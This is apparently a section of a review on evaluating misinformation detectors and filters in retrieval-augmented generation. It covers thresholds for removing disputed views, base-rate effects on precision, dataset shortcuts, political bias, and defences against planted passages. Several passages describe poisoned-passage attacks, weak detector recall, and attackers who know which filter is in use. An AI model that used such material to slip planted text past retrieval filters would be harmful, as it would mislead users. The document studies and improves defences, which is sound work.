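Tobacco is the strongest argument for worrying more about false balance. The companies only needed the safety of smoking to look like an open question, and a neutral summary of "both sides" would have given them that. Even a summary in proportion to the literature would have helped them, because 37% of Barnes and Bero's reviews found passive smoking harmless. Without the 29 that had industry-affiliated authors, the share falls to 13%. In 2003, the BMJ editorial *Effect of passive smoking on health* still described the impact of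 other people's smoke as under dispute. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes significant delays in dealing with tobacco's harm to the industry's disinformation. Later corrections can't undo the illness that occurs during such delays.

The strongest argument for worrying more about suppression is that its mistakes are hard to notice. Users who see two views can compare the evidence even if one view is bad, but they can't do this if the system has deleted one. The operator also receives no complaints about a passage that nobody saw. The same filter may affect the answers given to millions of people, so a single wrong rule removes the view for all of them.

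A filter that required agreement from several established sources might have kept an early warning about smoking out of answers for a decade. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking with lung cancer in 1939, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* dates a landmark confirmation to 1950.

The choice depends on how likely the view is to be wrong and how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that it is wrong, B the cost of showing it if it is wrong, and S the cost of removing it if it is right. Removal makes sense when

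p × B > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > S / (S + B)

If suppressing a true view does as much harm (S) as presenting a false one (B), the system should remove any view that is more likely wrong than right. If S is nine times B, it should remove a view only when it is at least 90% sure the view is wrong. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about what to remove, because they weigh S and B differently. B is very high for a claim that a household chemical cures croup, because a parent might act on it right away. For a theory about the origin of a virus, B is lower because a reader has less to lose by seeing an unproven theory, and S may be higher because investigators may need people to keep discussing it.

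An operator can often lower B, the harm from showing a wrong view, without deleting anything. In 1995 a chatbot could have answered that most reviews found passive smoking harmful, and that most of those that didn't had authors with ties to tobacco companies. That answer would have avoided a false balance while letting readers inspect the minority view. If such an explanation removed three-quarters of B, and the two mistakes had been equally harmful before, the threshold for deletion would rise from 50% to 80%. The explanation only helps if the generator passes it on, and in Schlichtkrull's tests models sometimes relayed a misleading document even when the prompt contained a correct refutation.

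## Measuring how well a detector works

Removing flagged documents helps only if most of the flags are right, and a detector that does well in tests can still produce mostly false flags in use. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 documents in a corpus are misleading, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 misleading documents, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones, so its precision is only 16%.

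The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of documents that are misleading:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

In general, for a base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

A researcher who tested this detector on equal numbers of misleading and sound documents would report 95% precision, but an operator might find that five out of six flags were wrong.

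Nobody knows the base rate of misleading documents in most corpora. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the results of 5 of 458 queries, but they hadn't chosen the queries to be typical. An operator can estimate the rate in its own corpus by having people label a random sample of documents, but if the rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one misleading document.

When misleading documents are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, this detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% before half of its flags were right. Showing that a rate is so low requires testing many sound documents. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent tests on sound documents, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Giri and colleagues' Evaluation Agent raised none in 85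 clean cases, so its true rate could be as high as 3.5%. At that rate, with 40% recall and 1% of cases poisoned, its precision would be only about 10%.

### What the ROC curve leaves out

Many papers summarise a detector's performance by the area under its ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Recall depends only on the misleading documents and the false positive rate only on the sound ones, so the AUC is the same whether 50% or 0.1% of documents are misleading. The AUC also counts performance at thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all sound documents.

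*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows that a detector's precision can fall sharply while its AUC barely changes. Verma trained classifiers on ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news articles, and tested them on a random sample of the collection and on topics absent from their training. Fake articles were also rarer in the new topics (12% instead of 46%). The best simple classifier's AUC fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987, but its precision fell from 99% to 70%.

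Two changes together caused this drop. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%, while fake articles became rarer. The lower base rate alone would have left precision at 96%, and the higher false positive rate alone would have left it at 94%.

DistilBERT, a small transformer, did much worse. On the new topics it had an AUC of 0.965, yet it flagged about 77% of the real articles. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics had been 0.9995, so the usual checks before deployment did not reveal the problem. Verma recommends reporting average precision, which, unlike AUC, depends on the base rate, along with results at the threshold in use.

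### Calibration and the choice of threshold

With the best possible threshold, DistilBERT's F1 on the new topics would have been 0.80 instead of 0.26. An operator needs calibrated scores to choose a good threshold in advance. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the documents it scores at 0.8 are misleading. Researchers check this by grouping documents by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its documents that are misleading.

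A detector that is calibrated at one base rate will be wrong at another. If only the base rate has changed, an operator can correct the score:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

On a test set that is half misleading, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a document is misleading are 9 to 1. In a corpus where 1% of documents are misleading, the same score means odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Adjusting for the base rate in this way wouldn't have been enough for Verma's classifiers, because their error rates changed along with the base rate.

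The relative harm of the two kinds of error then determines the threshold, by the same rule as for removing a disputed view. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. The document with a score of 0.9 should stay, because its corrected probability is 8%, below the threshold.

If the scores aren't calibrated, an operator can compare the total harm at different thresholds. Suppose that a lenient threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, while a strict one gives 70% and 0.5%. For 100,000 documents, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, the totals are:

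| Base rate | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,500 | 150,250 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 5,450 | 3,495 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,045 | 800 | 1,000 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the lenient threshold does five times as much harm as having no detector at all.

### Tests that are too easy

These calculations take recall and the false positive rate as given, but a flawed test set can make both look better than they are. In the ISOT dataset, the real articles come from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma found that a classifier could score perfectly from the subject tag alone, because real and fake articles had different tags. The agency's name appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. In a random split, 19% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

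Removing these clues lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the classifier could still recognise house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake ones. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most useful words. Testing on later articles from the same outlets hardly lowered the scores, so a split by date wouldn't have exposed the problem.

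Verma then tried the classifiers on 1,267 political statements with verdicts from PolitiFact. The classifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than always answering "real". The statements averaged 18 words and the ISOT articles about 415, so the change in format may explain part of the failure.

Synthetic falsehoods can also let a detector rely on cues unrelated to accuracy. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, point out that when researchers make false articles by editing true ones, a classifier can tell them apart by the editors' style. Using machine-written text to represent false text causes a similar problem. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors recognised machine-written fake news almost perfectly but did much worse on human-written fake news. A detector that had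 learned to treat machine-written text as false would also flag an accurate article drafted with a chatbot.

A detector can also take a shortcut by memorising each outlet's label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) gave each news site a random label and found that models could learn those labels about as well as the real ones. Every model did significantly worse when no site had articles in both the training set and the test set.

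Verhoeven and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification:

| Kept out of training | Score on familiar material | Score on the material kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Some topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
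| Some publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Performance fell sharply on new kinds of publisher but not on a new event, the pandemic, perhaps because established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about other news. Less varied training data widened the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers, which grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 when the data included only the most prolific publisher of each type.

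### Labels and adversaries

Each article in that test takes its publisher's label. Verhoeven and colleagues took the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, then read 157 articles from a range of publishers to see how well the labels fitted. They judged only 30 of the articles likely or almost certain to lack credibility, and 26 of those came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. A detector that correctly passed a credible article from a poorly rated publisher would be marked wrong.

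People also disagree about what to label. Some datasets count satire and propaganda as misinformation, while others exclude them. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), left- and right-leaning readers tended to overlook bias in statements that suited their politics, even when visual markers pointed to it. If all the annotators of a test set shared a political leaning, they might make the same mistakes, and their high agreement would hide those mistakes.

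Labelling errors distort a detector's measured performance most when misleading documents are rare. Suppose annotators correctly label the 1,000 misleading documents in a corpus of 100,000, but also mark 2% of the sound ones as misleading. The corpus then has 2,980 documents labelled misleading, 1,980 of them wrongly. A perfect detector would flag only the 1,000 that are misleading, so its measured recall would be 34%.

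*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reports severe quality problems in existing datasets and concludes that accuracy and F1 alone can be misleading measures of generative models. A language model's answer may differ from a label because the label is wrong, so an evaluator should read a sample of the mismatches before counting them all as errors.

Selection can also make a model look worse than it is, as with RAGUARD's misleading posts, which are the ones that GPT-4 misjudged.

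Another weakness of most tests of planted text is that the attacks weren't designed to get past the detector being tested. Results vary a lot even among standard attacks. Jin and colleagues found that CleanBase, which looks for clusters of similar documents, missed more planted texts when they were less alike. In Kumar and Sahaym's retest, removing a single surface feature made the RAGuard filter miss most of the planted passages. An attacker who knew which detector an operator used could probably reduce its recall at least as much.

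### Uneven errors

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated how often their classifier was right about publishers of each political leaning:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from reliable publishers wrongly flagged | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| Articles from questionable publishers correctly flagged | 46% | 46% | 31% |

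The classifier wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning publishers three times as often as reliable centrist ones. It also caught fewer articles from questionable right-leaning publishers, so it was worse at telling reliable from unreliable publishers on the right, not simply harsher on them. This was true even though its training data contained many more unreliable right-leaning publishers than unreliable left-leaning ones.

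Small publishers also fared badly. Each tenfold increase in the number of a publisher's articles in the training data multiplied the odds of a correct classification by 1.91. A new local outlet would therefore be at a disadvantage even with a detector that never looks up a source rating.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. A difference in average ratings doesn't prove unfairness, because the outlets may differ in quality. To test for unfairness, researchers have to compare outlets of similar reliability, as Verhoeven and colleagues did.

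Operators should make the same comparison by language and dialect. Persuasion-technique classifiers scored about ten F1 points lower on languages absent from their training data, so a threshold that works for English pages may not work for Georgian ones.

A detector's flags can be more reliable for some groups of publishers than for others, even if its error rates are the same for all of them. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, half the flags would be correct in a group where 5% of articles are misleading, but only 16% would be correct in a group where 1% are.

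### From flags to answers

A detector's error rate is an imperfect guide to its effect on the answers users see. If errors are independent, a detector with a 5% false positive rate removes at least one passage from 23% of sets of five sound passages, but the remaining passages often contain the same information. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter that removes passages that get an unusually large share of the generator's attention. It wrongly removed an average of 24% of sound passages, but answer accuracy fell by only 4–6%.

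Other defences lower accuracy far more. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building regulations. On clean data, a filter at the retrieval stage did not change accuracy on one search path but lowered it by 32 percentage points on another. Every version with an additional check at the generation stage lost 58 to 74 points.

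The test could not have shown a difference, because every clean document was already on an approved list. All of them got the same trust score, so the filter couldn't change their order. A better test would include new clean documents that nobody had yet approved.

The size of the loss can also depend on how a researcher counts unclear answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), an independent judge graded answers to 200 clean questions from HotpotQA. Without a defence, 87 were correct. With TrustRAG, the filter that looks for clusters of planted text, 20 of those 87 remained clearly correct, 5 became clearly wrong, and the judge couldn't settle the other 62. A paper that reported only the 5 wrong answers would make the defence look almost harmless.

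To find out whether a filter is worth using, an operator has to weigh its gain on bad passages against its loss on clean ones. If q is the share of questions that retrieve bad passages, the filter helps when

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG's clustering stage alone raised accuracy by 10 points when there was one planted document and lowered it by 4 points when there was none. Based on those figures, clustering alone would raise overall accuracy only if more than 29% of questions had a planted document.

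A fair test also needs the language model's score with no documents. Without that score, a reader might think *MIRAGE* had found good evidence in fully corrupted passages, when it had blocked them all and the model had answered from memory.

### Health questions with one document

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) included that comparison, using 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other health problems. Human assessors had already judged real web documents on these questions, which gave 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents.

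Six models answered each question with no document, then with one document at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each answer's stance, and the researchers counted how often it matched the medical consensus. These are the results for neutrally worded questions:

| Model and subject | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general health | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
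| GPT-5, general health | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% |

Harmful documents did much less damage on questions about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily to resist false claims about the pandemic.

The figures also suggest roughly where to set a threshold. For GPT-4.1 on general health, removing the only helpful document lowers the score by 9.3 points (98.2 − 88.9), and letting a harmful one through lowers it by 51.2 (88.9 − 37.7). A detector should therefore flag a document if it is more than 15% likely to be harmful (9.3/(9.3 + 51.2)). The same calculation gives a threshold of 36% on COVID-19, so even within health, one threshold doesn't suit every subject.

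These thresholds are very approximate. The 88.9% comes from 27 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100%. The intervals for helpful and harmful documents look narrower, but they were calculated as if each document were independent, even though there are on average more than six harmful documents per question. The threshold calculation also assumes that the model sees only one document.

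Helpful passages offered some protection in larger sets. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages and two harmful or machine-written ones, its answers were often all correct. When it received two helpful passages and eight of the most damaging machine-written kind, only 4% of its answers on general health were correct, even when the question hinted at the right answer. A detector might therefore help a lot by catching enough bad passages to leave the helpful ones in the majority.

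That kind of machine-written document was also far more damaging than real harmful pages. Given just one, GPT-4.1 answered 4.4% of general health questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for real harmful pages. A test that used only such documents would exaggerate how much a filter helps with real harmful pages.

The wording of the question mattered too. Without documents, GPT-4.1's score on general health fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the user presupposed the wrong answer, but a helpful document raised it to 93.0%. Wrongly removing that document would therefore lower the score by 26 points for a misinformed user, almost three times the drop for someone who asked neutrally.

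### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

The protocol in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* separates the harm done by false passages from the harm done by retrieval itself. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA without documents, and got 74 and 49 right. They then answered with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The main measure is the override rate:

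override rate = questions right without passages but wrong with them / questions right without passages

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 42 of its 74 correct answers when given three false passages and 28 when given clean passages. A perfect detector that replaced every false passage with a clean one would therefore save only about 14 answers.

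The clean passages probably did so badly because software picked them from Wikipedia by matching keywords, so they may not always have contained the answer. Some of the loss could also be chance, since a model that happened to get a question right once may get it wrong the next time. Asking every question again without documents would show how often this happens.

The protocol also rates the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged at most 0.4, so most were hedged. The override rate counts a cautious failure to answer the same as a confident falsehood, so it understates what a detector could prevent.

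The study was small, both models are now old, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the false passages. But the same design would work for testing a detector. Researchers could run all four mixtures with and without the filter, and compare each score to what the same model gets when it has no documents.

### What an adequate evaluation reports

- Recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, with margins of error
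- Precision at several realistic base rates
- Whether the scores are calibrated, and which costs determined the threshold
- Results on outlets and topics absent from training, on misleading documents that people really published, and against an attacker who knows the detector
- Who labelled the documents, by what definition, and how often they disagreed
- False positive rates by political leaning, language and size of outlet
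- The accuracy of answers with and without the filter, on clean, mixed and misleading passages, and with no documents at all, counting refusals separately from wrong answers
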